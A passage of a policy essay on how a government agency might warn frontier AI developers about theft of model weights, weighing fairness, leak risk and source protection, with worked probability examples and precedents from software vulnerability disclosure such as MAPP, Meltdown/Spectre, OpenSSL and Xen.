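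The developer could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions. But in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a court can compel an agency to act only where the law requires a specific action. No law requires a warning about stolen weights. If the agency withheld the warning for lack of a clearance, the suit would be even harder to win, since courts rarely second-guess clearance decisions.

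Retaliation is a more promising claim because it doesn't depend on a right to the warning. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government may not deny people a benefit because of their speech, even if they have no right to that benefit. A developer dropped from a warning list after criticising the Pentagon could make this claim. It would first have to find out that it had been dropped, and it would need evidence of the motive.

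A developer that won in court might still not get the warning, and by then the hackers might have been inside its network for a year. A judge could order officials to reconsider the developer's place on the list without considering the forbidden reason, but would be very reluctant to order them to hand over intelligence.

### Whether fairness is a reason to withhold a warning

Officials can reasonably answer complaints about favouritism by saying that a warning is security help, meant to stop a foreign government or criminal group from getting a dangerous model. If the agency can safely tell only three developers, keeping quiet to be fair to the other five would help only the hackers. The same reasoning supports Gray's defence of Google, since Yahoo's users would have been no safer if Google had delayed its own fix.

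Warning some developers prevents more thefts than warning none, but fewer than warning all of them. Suppose each of eight developers has a 20 per cent chance of having its weights stolen by a particular group, and a warning halves that chance. If the agency warns nobody, the expected number of thefts is 1.6. Warning three developers reduces it to 1.3, and warning all eight reduces it to 0.8.

This assumes that protecting one developer doesn't put another in more danger. If the hackers want just one model and will take it from any developer that has left the contractor route open, warning three of the eight developers may only redirect them. Once those three have closed the route, there is still one theft, and each of the other five has a 20 per cent chance of being the victim, up from 12.5 per cent with no warnings.

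Real hackers probably fall somewhere between these cases. Some will give up or take longer to find another way in, so selective warning should usually prevent some thefts. But others may turn to firms that weren't warned, so an agency can't assume that excluding a firm leaves it no worse off. The agency needs a reason to exclude each firm, such as a serious risk to a source, and should still send that firm whatever it can release safely.

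### Making selective warnings fairer

An agency could start by publishing its criteria. To receive warnings, a developer might have to train models above a certain level, name two security contacts and sign a confidentiality agreement, with a clearance needed only for classified details. Developers would then feel less pressure to please officials, because they could see that their opinions and contract terms weren't on the list. Criteria such as "trustworthy" or "cooperative" would help very little, since officials could still interpret them as they liked.

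A developer refused a place on the list also needs a way to appeal. An inspector general or another cleared reviewer outside the agency that runs the list could check the reasons, even if they were classified. Appeals should concern a place on the list and be heard before an emergency, because there is no time for a hearing about a particular warning while hackers are copying files.

Warning developers at the same time would limit any head start. After calling the apparent victim, which needs to act first, the agency could brief cleared developers and send a sanitised version to the rest at the same hour. If the sanitised text isn't ready, the agency could at least tell developers to have staff available. Jussi Eronen of Finland's cyber security centre similarly said of Heartbleed that it would have helped to tell software suppliers that something major was coming on 7 April. But the agency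 shouldn't delay an urgent briefing for days so that all developers can be warned together.

Removing the victim's name from the general notice makes it harder for recipients to exploit the warning in sales, hiring and share trading, but the choice of recipients can still reveal who the victim is. If the agency calls Firm C privately and then writes only to the other seven developers, any that discuss the letter with Firm C will notice that it didn't get one. The agency can avoid this by sending the same notice to all eight.

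The agency should also limit how recipients may use a warning, because the Traffic Light Protocol only restricts how widely they may share it. A short agreement could confine use to security and ban any mention of the warning in sales, recruitment or advertising. It could also require each developer to record who read the warning and to stop those people from trading shares in AI companies until the news is public or out of date. It would still be hard to prove that a sales pitch was based on a warning, but investigators could start by questioning the people on the list.

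## Whether warning more firms makes a leak more likely

A confidentiality agreement is little use once someone has passed the warning to the hackers. If the group that copied Firm C's weights learns that an agency has noticed, it can delete its tools, abandon the servers the agency was watching and switch to a way in that hasn't been discovered.

The agency may also lose its source. A group that realises someone is reading its messages will change how it communicates, and the agency may hear nothing more for years. If the source is a person, the group will ask who knew about the contractor's account, and the informant could go to prison or be killed. The leak also hurts Firm C, because its customers may read about the theft before the firm knows what happened.

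The damage from a leak depends on who hears it. A leak to a rival's sales team embarrasses Firm C but may never reach the hackers, while a leak to a newspaper embarrasses the firm and alerts the hackers at the same time.

### Weighing a warning against its source

Before sharing, an agency compares what the warning would achieve with the future intelligence it might cost. American military planners call this comparison an intelligence gain/loss assessment. In Firm C's case, officials would probably ask:

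- How much theft would the warning prevent, and would a vaguer version prevent nearly as much?
- How many members of the hacking group knew the facts in the warning? If thirty knew, it points at nobody. If three knew, the informant is in danger.
- Could a developer plausibly have found the same thing in its own logs?
- What else is the source likely to provide, and could another source replace it?

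The simplest test is to share a warning if G > q × L, where G is the harm the warning would prevent, q is the chance that it exposes the source, and L is the later harm the source would otherwise help prevent. Suppose a warning would prevent half a theft on average, and the source would help prevent two more thefts if it stayed hidden. Sharing is then worthwhile if the chance of exposure is below 25 per cent.

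This scale can't measure the loss of an informant's life, and all three numbers are guesses. L also counts only if the agency would act on the later reports, because reports it never uses, for fear of exposing the source, prevent no harm. The agency that owns the source is probably biased towards silence, because it bears the loss while the developers get most of the gain. The FBI's older policy of strongly favouring victim notification works against that bias.

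### The simplest model of a leak

Suppose an agency warns n firms, and each leaks with probability p, independently of the others. One firm keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, and all of them keep it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each firm independently has a 3 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 17 per cent with six firms and 46 per cent with twenty. Each extra firm adds slightly less than the one before, because another firm may already have leaked. The sixth firm adds 2.6 percentage points and the twentieth adds 1.7.

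The risk also builds up over repeated warnings. If each firm has an independent 3 per cent chance of leaking each warning, the chance of at least one leak after ten warnings to the same six firms is 84 per cent. The 3 per cent is only an illustration, and no agency appears to have published a measured rate.

### Where the model goes wrong

Leaks come from individual people, so the risk depends on how many people read a warning. If each reader has a 0.3 per cent chance of leaking it, a firm with ten readers has a risk of about 3 per cent, as in the simple model. A single firm with sixty readers is as risky as six firms with ten each, at about 16 per cent, while twenty firms with two readers each carry a risk of only 11 per cent. An agency worried about leaks should therefore care at least as much about the number of readers as about the number of firms.

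Leaks aren't independent either. If every firm discusses the warning on the same email service, and the only risk is that hackers can read that service, the warning leaks from all of the firms or none. In that extreme case the chance of a leak stays at 3 per cent however many firms the agency warns, so the formula exaggerates the risk of warning more firms.

The threat itself can also cause a leak. The agency is warning firms that are likely targets, and an intruder may already be reading the security team's email at one of them. Firm D might be very good at keeping secrets and still expose the warning to an intruder this way, so the risk is highest at the firms that most need the warning.

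Warning more firms can also make exposure more likely even if nobody leaks, because the hackers can infer a warning from how the firms respond. Suppose all eight developers suspend their contractors' access on the same afternoon. A group trying stolen contractor passwords will notice. One firm's change could be routine maintenance, but eight at once would look like a response to a warning.

### Microsoft's early notices to security vendors

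The longest public record of one organisation sharing secrets with many firms comes from the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Microsoft releases fixes for flaws in its software on a regular Tuesday each month. Through MAPP, it describes the flaws to security companies beforehand so their products can protect customers who haven't yet installed the fixes.

In March 2012 Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Two days later it learned that code for crashing unpatched machines was publicly available. Wee (2012), a director in Microsoft's security group, wrote that the code appeared to match details the company had given MAPP members. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised a data packet in the code as his own, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He had sent it to the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers'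 findings to software makers, and the initiative denied being the source.

In May, Wee (2012) announced in *MAPP Update* that a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its non-disclosure agreement and that Microsoft had expelled it. This appears to be the only breach in MAPP's history that Microsoft has publicly attributed to a particular member. Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* reported that Microsoft did not reveal how it had identified DPTech or exactly what the firm had done, so it is unclear whether DPTech published the code, passed it to someone who did, or was careless with it.

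In the later cases, a leak is only suspected. Windows Central's *Attack on Microsoft Exchange servers may have been caused by a leak* describes a possible MAPP leak before the 2021 attacks on Microsoft's email servers. In July 2025 Chinese hackers attacked SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. ProPublica reported that Microsoft found they were exploiting SharePoint's flaws by 7 July, a day before it released a patch. The attacks hit as many as 400 organisations, and experts thought a rogue MAPP member was the most likely explanation, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft restricts access to its cyber early warning systems*.

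The timing is consistent with a leak, since members would have had the details before the patch, but hackers could also have found the flaws on their own. Microsoft investigated whether a leak had led to the attacks, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025), but the company does not appear to have published a finding that any member was responsible.

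It tightened the rules anyway. From July 2025 it limited access for members in countries that require companies to report software flaws to the government, including China. About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to MAPP at the time, Windows Central reported. Microsoft stopped giving them sample attack code and planned to send a general written description when it released each patch. The current rules are slightly more generous to such firms, allowing them six hours' notice. Microsoft now sorts members into four tiers:

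| Tier | Notice before the patch | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Includes firms that must report flaws to a government |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Firms without such a duty |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced firms that share threat data and have no such duty |
| Validate | Not stated | Invited firms that help test Microsoft's guidance |

An agency could easily ask the question behind these tiers, which is whether any law or parent company obliges a developer to pass on what it hears. The tiers also limit how long a member has to misuse a secret. A time limit works less well for warnings about stolen weights, because Microsoft knows exactly when its patch will end the need for secrecy, while an agency may want to protect an informant indefinitely.

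### A rough leak rate

MAPP's early record gives a very rough estimate of p. MAPP began in 2008 and had 47 members by July 2009, according to Microsoft (2009). *Does one bad apple spoil Microsoft's vulnerability sharing program?*, a 2012 commentary mirrored by MacSurfer, counted one confirmed leak in four years and called that an impressive record. If 47 members each received 48 monthly notices, Microsoft sent about 2,250. One leak in 2,250 is about 0.04 per cent, far below the 3 per cent in the example. At that rate, the chance of a leak from a warning to twenty firms would be under 1 per cent.

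The true leak rate was probably higher. Microsoft caught the 2012 leak because the code appeared in public, and it could easily have missed a member that quietly passed details to a government. If there were ten leaks for every one Microsoft confirmed, the rate would be about 0.4 per cent, and the chance of at least one leak among twenty firms would be about 8 per cent.

It is also hard to know how well the estimate applies to threat warnings. Any hacker can use the details of an unpatched flaw, so a MAPP member who wanted to sell them would have many potential buyers. A warning about one hacking group is worth much less to anyone outside that group, though a journalist would be very interested in the theft of a frontier model.

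### How the Meltdown and Spectre secret came out

The Meltdown and Spectre chip flaws are a good test of the model, because many competing companies kept them secret for about seven months. Google's researchers told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017, and the companies agreed to keep quiet until 9 January 2018. The group grew to include the large cloud companies and the makers of the main operating systems.

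Like the smaller cloud companies, federal cyber officials were not warned before the news broke. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed them because it knew of no attacks that used the flaws. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had meanwhile told some Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba. Some people worried that Beijing might have heard before Washington, but there is no public evidence that it did.

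The secret leaked through work on the fix. Volunteers and company engineers write Linux, the free operating system on most cloud servers, largely in public. In late 2017 they rushed through a major change to how Linux separates its own memory from that of ordinary programs. The change slowed some computers, so outsiders began to wonder what could justify it. On 26 December an AMD engineer publicly proposed exempting AMD's chips, explaining that they were not vulnerable to the type of attack the change prevented. The explanation also hinted at which chip feature was at fault.

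The Register, a technology news site, was able to publish the outline on 2 January without anyone leaking a confidential document. Google and the chip makers released the details the next day, six days early.

This suggests that people can keep a secret fairly well. If each company's chance of leaking had been 3 per cent a month, a leak would have been very likely over those seven months. But outsiders still inferred the secret by watching defenders at work. A journalist would find it hard to do the same with AI developers, because they don't publish changes to their network security. A group already inside a developer's network would find it much easier.

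### Insiders at AI developers

Someone inside a frontier developer could pass a warning to a foreign government or a competitor, and recent cases suggest that the risk is real. The clearest case is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors showed that he took confidential files about the chips and software Google uses to train large models. He uploaded more than 500 of them to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). While he was still at Google, one Chinese technology company offered him a senior job, and he founded another.

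In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The theft convictions stand. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

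The other cases are unproven. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, after the company found an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room. Prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept conversations, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

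Prosecutors now allege that investigators found dozens of recordings, including at least one of a meeting with foreign government representatives, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors want a judge to revoke Alfozan's bail because of his ties to Saudi Arabia. His lawyer argued in an earlier motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for the Saudi government, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

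Whatever the court decides about Alfozan, the per-person model does not account for leaks through a recorder. If an agency had briefed two trustworthy executives in that room, the warning could have leaked even if neither of them repeated it. A secure room and a search for hidden devices would help more than a stricter promise of secrecy.

A warning can also leak when people who know about it change jobs. In August 2025 xAI sued a former researcher, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken trade secrets to bring to OpenAI (Bloomberg, *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, 2025). Even without taking any files, a security engineer who moved from Firm A to Firm D could remember that hackers had robbed Firm C.

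None of these people is known to have leaked a government warning, and three cases are too few to estimate a leak rate for companies with thousands of employees, most of whom would never see a warning. Ding's case mainly shows that a determined insider can keep taking material for a year, so it is risky to store a detailed warning on a developer's ordinary document system.

### Protections and what they cost

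Sanitising a warning makes a leak less damaging, but not less likely. Hackers who read "check contractor accounts in early March" still learn that somebody has noticed them, though they have less to help them find the informant. Sanitising also removes useful detail and takes time. Even then, several warnings that each look harmless may together reveal something only one member of the hackers' group could have known.

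An agency can find a leaker by giving each recipient a slightly different copy. Choosing between two wordings in each of three places produces 2³ = 8 versions, enough for one at each of eight developers. Seven places produce 128, enough for ten readers at each developer. The agency should vary only the phrasing, because a changed address or date would make a recipient search for the wrong thing.

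Auriemma's packet accidentally served as a marked copy. It tied the public code to his original report, but if all MAPP members had received the same material, it couldn't by itself show which one was responsible. Marks are also easy to lose. A Google security manager testified that Ding evaded the company's systems by cutting and pasting data in a way that removed identifying information, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Someone who summarises a warning over the phone removes every mark in it. Even when a mark survives, it shows only whose copy got out, and that person may not have leaked it, because hackers may have broken into their email.

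Marking therefore works mostly as a deterrent. Microsoft didn't name DPTech until May 2012, weeks after the attack code became public. An agency that took as long to trace a leak about Firm C could punish the leaker, but the hackers would already have the information.

Naming the recipients in advance is simpler. With the earlier 0.3 per cent risk per reader, limiting eight developers to two readers each cuts the chance of a leak from 21 per cent to under 5 per cent. But the two readers may not know how to search the cluster's logs, and both may be unreachable when the agency calls. They could ask an engineer to check certain accounts without explaining why, but an engineer who doesn't know the reason may miss something important or put off the check. The list of names also needs protecting, because a hacker who obtained it would know whose email to read.

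An agency can send indicators straight to security equipment, as ECS did through network providers, so that few people read them. Microsoft requires MAPP members to be able to exchange data automatically, though people at those companies still write the protections. Automatic delivery works for a list of hostile addresses, but not for a warning that hackers have bribed an employee, which a person has to read.

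Blocking the connection can also tip off the hackers. If their server suddenly can't reach any of eight developers, they will probably guess that someone has identified it. The equipment could raise a silent alert instead, but then the developer has to let suspicious traffic continue while its staff investigate. That may be acceptable for a few hours if the intruder is looking around, but very harmful if the intruder is copying weights.

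Developers can make it harder to infer that they received a warning by disguising their response. They could suspend contractors' access in small groups over several days, or present the change as part of a routine audit. They could also run such audits regularly, so that the response to a real warning wouldn't stand out. These methods are slower than closing every account at once, so if copying is still under way, Firm C should close the thief's route immediately, even though the thief will notice.

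## A worked comparison of the three rules

Whom to warn depends on how sure the agency is about the victim, how much a warning would help and how much harm a leak would do. No government has published figures for these, so every number in this example is invented. The developers' letters have also changed from earlier sections, and Developer A is now the most likely victim.

Hackers are copying the weights of one of eight developers. The agency thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the victim is A, a 25 per cent chance that it is B, and a 2.5 per cent chance for each of the other six. The theft would do 100 units of harm, and warning the true victim averts half of that on average. Each recipient independently has a 3 per cent chance of leaking the warning. The score for any group of recipients is:

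50 × (chance that the victim is in the group) − (cost of a leak) × (chance of at least one leak)

If the agency warns only A and a leak does 60 units of harm, the score is 50 × 0.6 − 60 × 0.03 = 28.2. For larger groups, the formula in the previous section gives the chance of a leak.

| Who gets the warning | Chance the victim hears | Chance of a leak | Score if a leak costs 60 | Score if a leak costs 200 |
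|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 60% | 3.0% | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| All eight | 100% | 21.6% | 37.0 | 6.7 |
| Trusted list: A and two unlikely victims | 65% | 8.7% | 27.3 | 15.0 |
| Trusted list: A, B and one unlikely victim | 87.5% | 8.7% | 38.5 | 26.3 |

If we assume the less harmful leak, warning all eight firms is much better than warning A alone, because there is a 40 per cent chance that A is the wrong firm. Warning A alone is much better if we assume the more harmful leak. The two options are equal when the harm from a leak is about 107, slightly more than the harm from the theft itself. A leak could plausibly do that much harm if it exposed a source who would have helped prevent several later thefts.

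The first trusted list never scores highest. The second, which replaces one unlikely victim with B, has the same chance of a leak and beats the other three options at both costs. The trusted-firm rule therefore works well only if the trusted firms are also the likely targets. A list of three unlikely victims would have scored −1.5 and −13.7, which is worse than telling nobody. The running example was close to this case, since Firm C was not one of the three cleared firms.

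The trusted developers and the exposed ones might overlap quite well in practice, because the developers with the best models probably attract both government contracts and hackers. But a trusted list can easily miss exposed firms. In 2012 the developers of Xen, software that lets one machine run many separate virtual computers, reviewed how they had handled a serious flaw. *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217*, a discussion on the xen-devel mailing list, describes a cloud company that had asked for early notice but appeared too small to qualify. Xen widened its eligibility rules the following year.

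Warning only A and B would have scored 39.0 if the harm from a leak is 60 and 30.7 if it is 200, better than anything in the table. Warning the third firm on the list as well would add more leak risk than protection. A firm is worth adding if 50 times its chance of being the victim exceeds the harm from a leak times the extra chance of one. For the first few recipients, that requires at least a 3 to 4 per cent chance of being the victim if the harm is 60, and 11 to 12 per cent if it is 200. B meets both thresholds, and the other six firms meet neither. Warning all eight would beat warning A and B only if the harm from a leak were less than about 48.

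These results are sensitive to the 3 per cent leak rate. At the 0.4 per cent rate estimated from Microsoft's early notices, warning all eight developers would score 43.7 even if the harm from a leak were set at 200, ahead of warning only A and B at 40.9. *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy*, a guide from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, uses the same arithmetic with a rate of 1 in 1,000, which gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one leak among 1,000 parties. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about flaws in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, so eight developers would be a small group by its standards.

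### What the scores leave out

The comparison's biggest omission is probably the benefit of a warning to developers the hackers haven't reached. *AI Integrity* (2026), a proposal for defending AI models against hidden tampering, recommends that agencies send developers real-time alerts about operations against the AI sector, partly for this reason. If a leak does 60 units of damage, a benefit of only a third of a unit to each recipient that isn't the victim makes warning all eight developers better than warning A and B. If a leak does 200 units of damage, the benefit has to be a little over 4 units each. A benefit that large could be realistic when the hackers use a method that works on several developers, but not when they exploit a flaw in software that only A uses.

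The model also uses the same leak rate for every developer. If the hackers are reading A's email, though, an emailed warning might have a 20 per cent chance of reaching them. With a leak scored at −200, warning A by email scores −10. A phone call or a visit avoids most of that risk, so the method of delivery can matter more than the choice of recipients.

The comparison also leaves out harm to competition. This harm could count against a narrow warning, which excludes rivals, or a wide one, which may reveal to them that A is in trouble, but nobody has measured either effect well enough to put a number on it.

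Finally, the model assumes that the agency sends one message once. A real agency can change both the message and the recipients as it learns more.

### Warning in stages

Under staged warning, the agency would give A and B the details first, send a sanitised version to all eight developers after a fixed delay, and publish an advisory last. No agency appears to have adopted such a rule for AI developers, but software security has a similar practice. People who find a software flaw often agree to an embargo, during which only those who need to prepare a fix or protect users know about it.

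OpenSSL, the encryption project whose software contained the Heartbleed flaw, has a policy very close to this. Under its *Security Policy*, OpenSSL usually sends details and patches to selected organisations, mainly makers of operating systems, two weeks before it publicly releases a fix for a moderate or more serious flaw. A week before the release, it tells everyone the date and the severity, but gives no details of the flaw.

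Researchers have used similar sequences elsewhere. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a study of cyber disclosure in Chile, describes notifying operators with unusually severe problems before publishing anything, while giving sector-level findings to the national authorities. It withholds details about individual operators until they have had time to fix the problems. For AI, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes that a central coordinator collect evidence of dangerous model abilities and tell defenders before the public. The proposal doesn't cover stolen weights, but the order of recipients is the same.

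A version for stolen weights might look like this:

| Stage | Message | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely victims | Everything the agency can release | A developer's chance of being the victim passes a set threshold | The FBI, with the agency that owns the source |
| All developers | Sanitised notice | 72 hours pass, the warning leaks, or the hackers reach another developer | Automatic, unless an outside official approves a delay |
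| The public | Advisory on methods and defences | Developers have closed the route, the hackers clearly know, or a review date arrives | A named senior official |

The 72 hours and the choice of officials are examples. Software embargoes usually end when a fix is ready, but a warning based on an informant's report has no equivalent endpoint, so the second and third stages need their own dates.

The second stage makes sense mostly as prevention. Suppose the sanitised notice averts 20 units of harm if one of the other six is the victim, and a leak of the notice causes 20. On average, the notice then averts 3 units and causes about 3.3, so almost any benefit to developers the hackers haven't reached yet would make it worthwhile.

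### Telling the likely victims

The threshold for a call should be based on the estimated harm from a leak, as in the example. The agency that owns the source has a reason to exaggerate that harm, so the FBI or another agency should be able to challenge the estimate. The call shouldn't wait for a committee, because hackers can copy a model in a few hours.

The agency may still call the wrong developers. In the example, there is a 15 per cent chance that neither A nor B is the victim, and the real victim would hear nothing specific in the first stage. Searches by A and B can help correct this. Suppose a victim would find evidence of the theft 80 per cent of the time, and both A and B find nothing. The chance that A is the victim falls to about 38 per cent and B to about 16 per cent, while each of the other six rises from 2.5 to about 8 per cent. If the harm from a leak is 60, the agency should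 now give the other six the detail too. If it is 200, the six should wait for the sanitised notice.

Officials also need to know beforehand whom to call, because the middle of a theft is a bad time to vet new developers. The Xen Project's list of organisations that get early notice grew by 27 between 26 September and 1 October 2014, around the time of the embargo on a flaw called XSA-108, according to the change history in its *Security policy*. The project later consulted its community about how to handle applications that arrive during an embargo.

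Commercial interests can influence early access too. In September 2014, five months after Heartbleed, OpenSSL announced that nobody could pay for advance notice, as IT World Canada reported. It also banned recipients from advertising their early access as a competitive advantage, according to The Register (2014). The current policy contains neither rule and allows OpenSSL to give advance notice to organisations with which it has a commercial relationship. That may be a sensible way to fund free software, but a government should not let a commercial relationship get its contractors earlier warnings.

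In the xen-devel thread *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217* (2012), one Xen developer argued that no early-notice list could be fair unless it let everyone in, because cloud companies on the list could protect their own services early, a bigger advantage than just knowing about a flaw. The developer wanted Xen to tell only the people needed to make a fix, then publish the fix to everyone at once. For weight theft, the same argument is a good reason to warn only the likely victims before the general notice, and to include other trusted firms only if their help is needed.

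### Telling every developer

The delay gives A and B time to investigate, and may let the FBI watch the hackers. But it leaves the other six exposed. Suppose the hackers have a 2 per cent chance each day of breaking into another developer, and the general notice would avert half of a 100-unit loss. Three days of delay then add about 3 units to the expected loss, and two weeks add about 12.

Software projects have chosen fairly short delays. Xen usually publishes two working weeks after giving private notice. A version of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* from earlier in 2026 let people postpone the release of a finished fix only for testing and large rollouts, for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

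The closest published rule on when a government body may delay a warning is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026). It covers reports that software makers send to a national cyber response team about flaws hackers are already exploiting, or about severe incidents. The team normally passes a report to its counterparts in countries where the product is on sale. It may delay only if sharing would create more risk than benefit, handling limits such as the Traffic Light Protocol wouldn't solve the problem, and at least one of these conditions holds:

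- the maker expects to have a fix or other protection within 72 hours, in which case the team must share the report if none appears in time;
- the report contains enough detail for someone to build an attack;
- the team can send a partial version that is good enough for the others to protect themselves, with the full report to follow once a fix or other protection is available;
- the team is acting as an intermediary in a coordinated disclosure that is still under way.

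A team that delays sharing a report must tell the EU's cybersecurity agency why and when it will share it. A team may also withhold a report from a single counterpart whose ability to keep secrets is in doubt, until that counterpart fixes the problem. The regulation covers sharing between public bodies, so it gives no company a right to a warning. But an American agency could copy most of it, including the provision that lets a recipient regain access once it fixes the problem.

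Someone will almost certainly ask for more time. A may not want its rivals to hear, and the FBI may want to keep watching the hackers. Once Xen's private list has the details of a flaw, Xen's security team controls late changes to the publication date, so that list members can't pressure the person who found the flaw. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* require a definite end date and forbid indefinite delay, including through repeated extensions. For stolen weights, an official outside both the FBI and the agency with the source could approve one extension, in writing and with a new date.

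The sanitised notice might also reveal more than the agency intended. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, reported that attackers were probing a website within about ten minutes of developers sharing a patch for discussion (Willison 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). He also found that his own AI agents could find the flaw from a rough idea of it (quoted in Schneier 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). A notice that vaguely mentions "software that manages training clusters" might therefore help other hackers find the same flaw. Advice to check contractor accounts is safer, since there is no hidden flaw to find.

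Developers' reactions can also reveal the secret. Xen normally lets list members install a fix early, but only with permission, and it can impose restrictions if visible changes might help outsiders rediscover the flaw. In May 2026 an embargo on a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag ended five days early after a researcher noticed the fix in public code and worked out what it was for. In *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, Jericho (2026) uses this case to argue that an embargo among twenty vendors is much more likely to fail than one between two. OpenSSL's *Security Policy Update on prenotifications* (2020) notes that telling more people also takes longer, though that would hardly matter with eight developers.

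If the detailed warning leaks during the delay, the agency should send the general notice at once. CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* advises organisations to be ready to end an embargo immediately and publish whatever advice they have. Even a partial leak should make them consider moving faster. A leak about an informant is harder to handle because the agency may need a few hours to get that person to safety before it confirms anything.

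### Telling the public

Other potential victims, such as cloud hosts and staffing firms, may be warned only at the last stage. The agency could publish once the eight developers have closed the route, or earlier if the hackers clearly know that someone has noticed them. It also needs a review date, perhaps 90 days after the first call, because the end of an embargo doesn't by itself oblige anyone to publish, as CERT/CC's principles state.

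American aviation law is a useful model for choosing who decides. *Information about threats to civil aviation*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires presidential guidelines to name the officials who decide, case by case, whether to tell the public about a threat. Those officials must consider how specific and credible the threat is, whether passengers could do anything about it, and the need to protect intelligence sources. They may limit a warning to selected travellers only if the threat applies to nobody else. Applied to developers, that rule would allow a private warning to A about a flaw in its own software but require a wider warning about a staffing firm that supplies several laboratories.

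An advisory can expose a source even months later. Linux developers' disclosure rules suggest a partial solution. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes rules under which they publish the fix for a flaw but keep the code that triggers it private. An agency could likewise publish the defence, such as requiring physical security keys for contractors, without ever revealing how it learned of the theft.

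The same rules treat flaws found with AI's help as public from the start, because several researchers tend to find them within a day. This is a strong reason to skip the private stages when a theft relied on a flaw that other hackers could quickly find. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) opposes letting AI's speed override a disclosure process based on people and trust, in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*. Fox's position seems closer to right for an intercepted boast, because no AI agent can rediscover what one informant saw.
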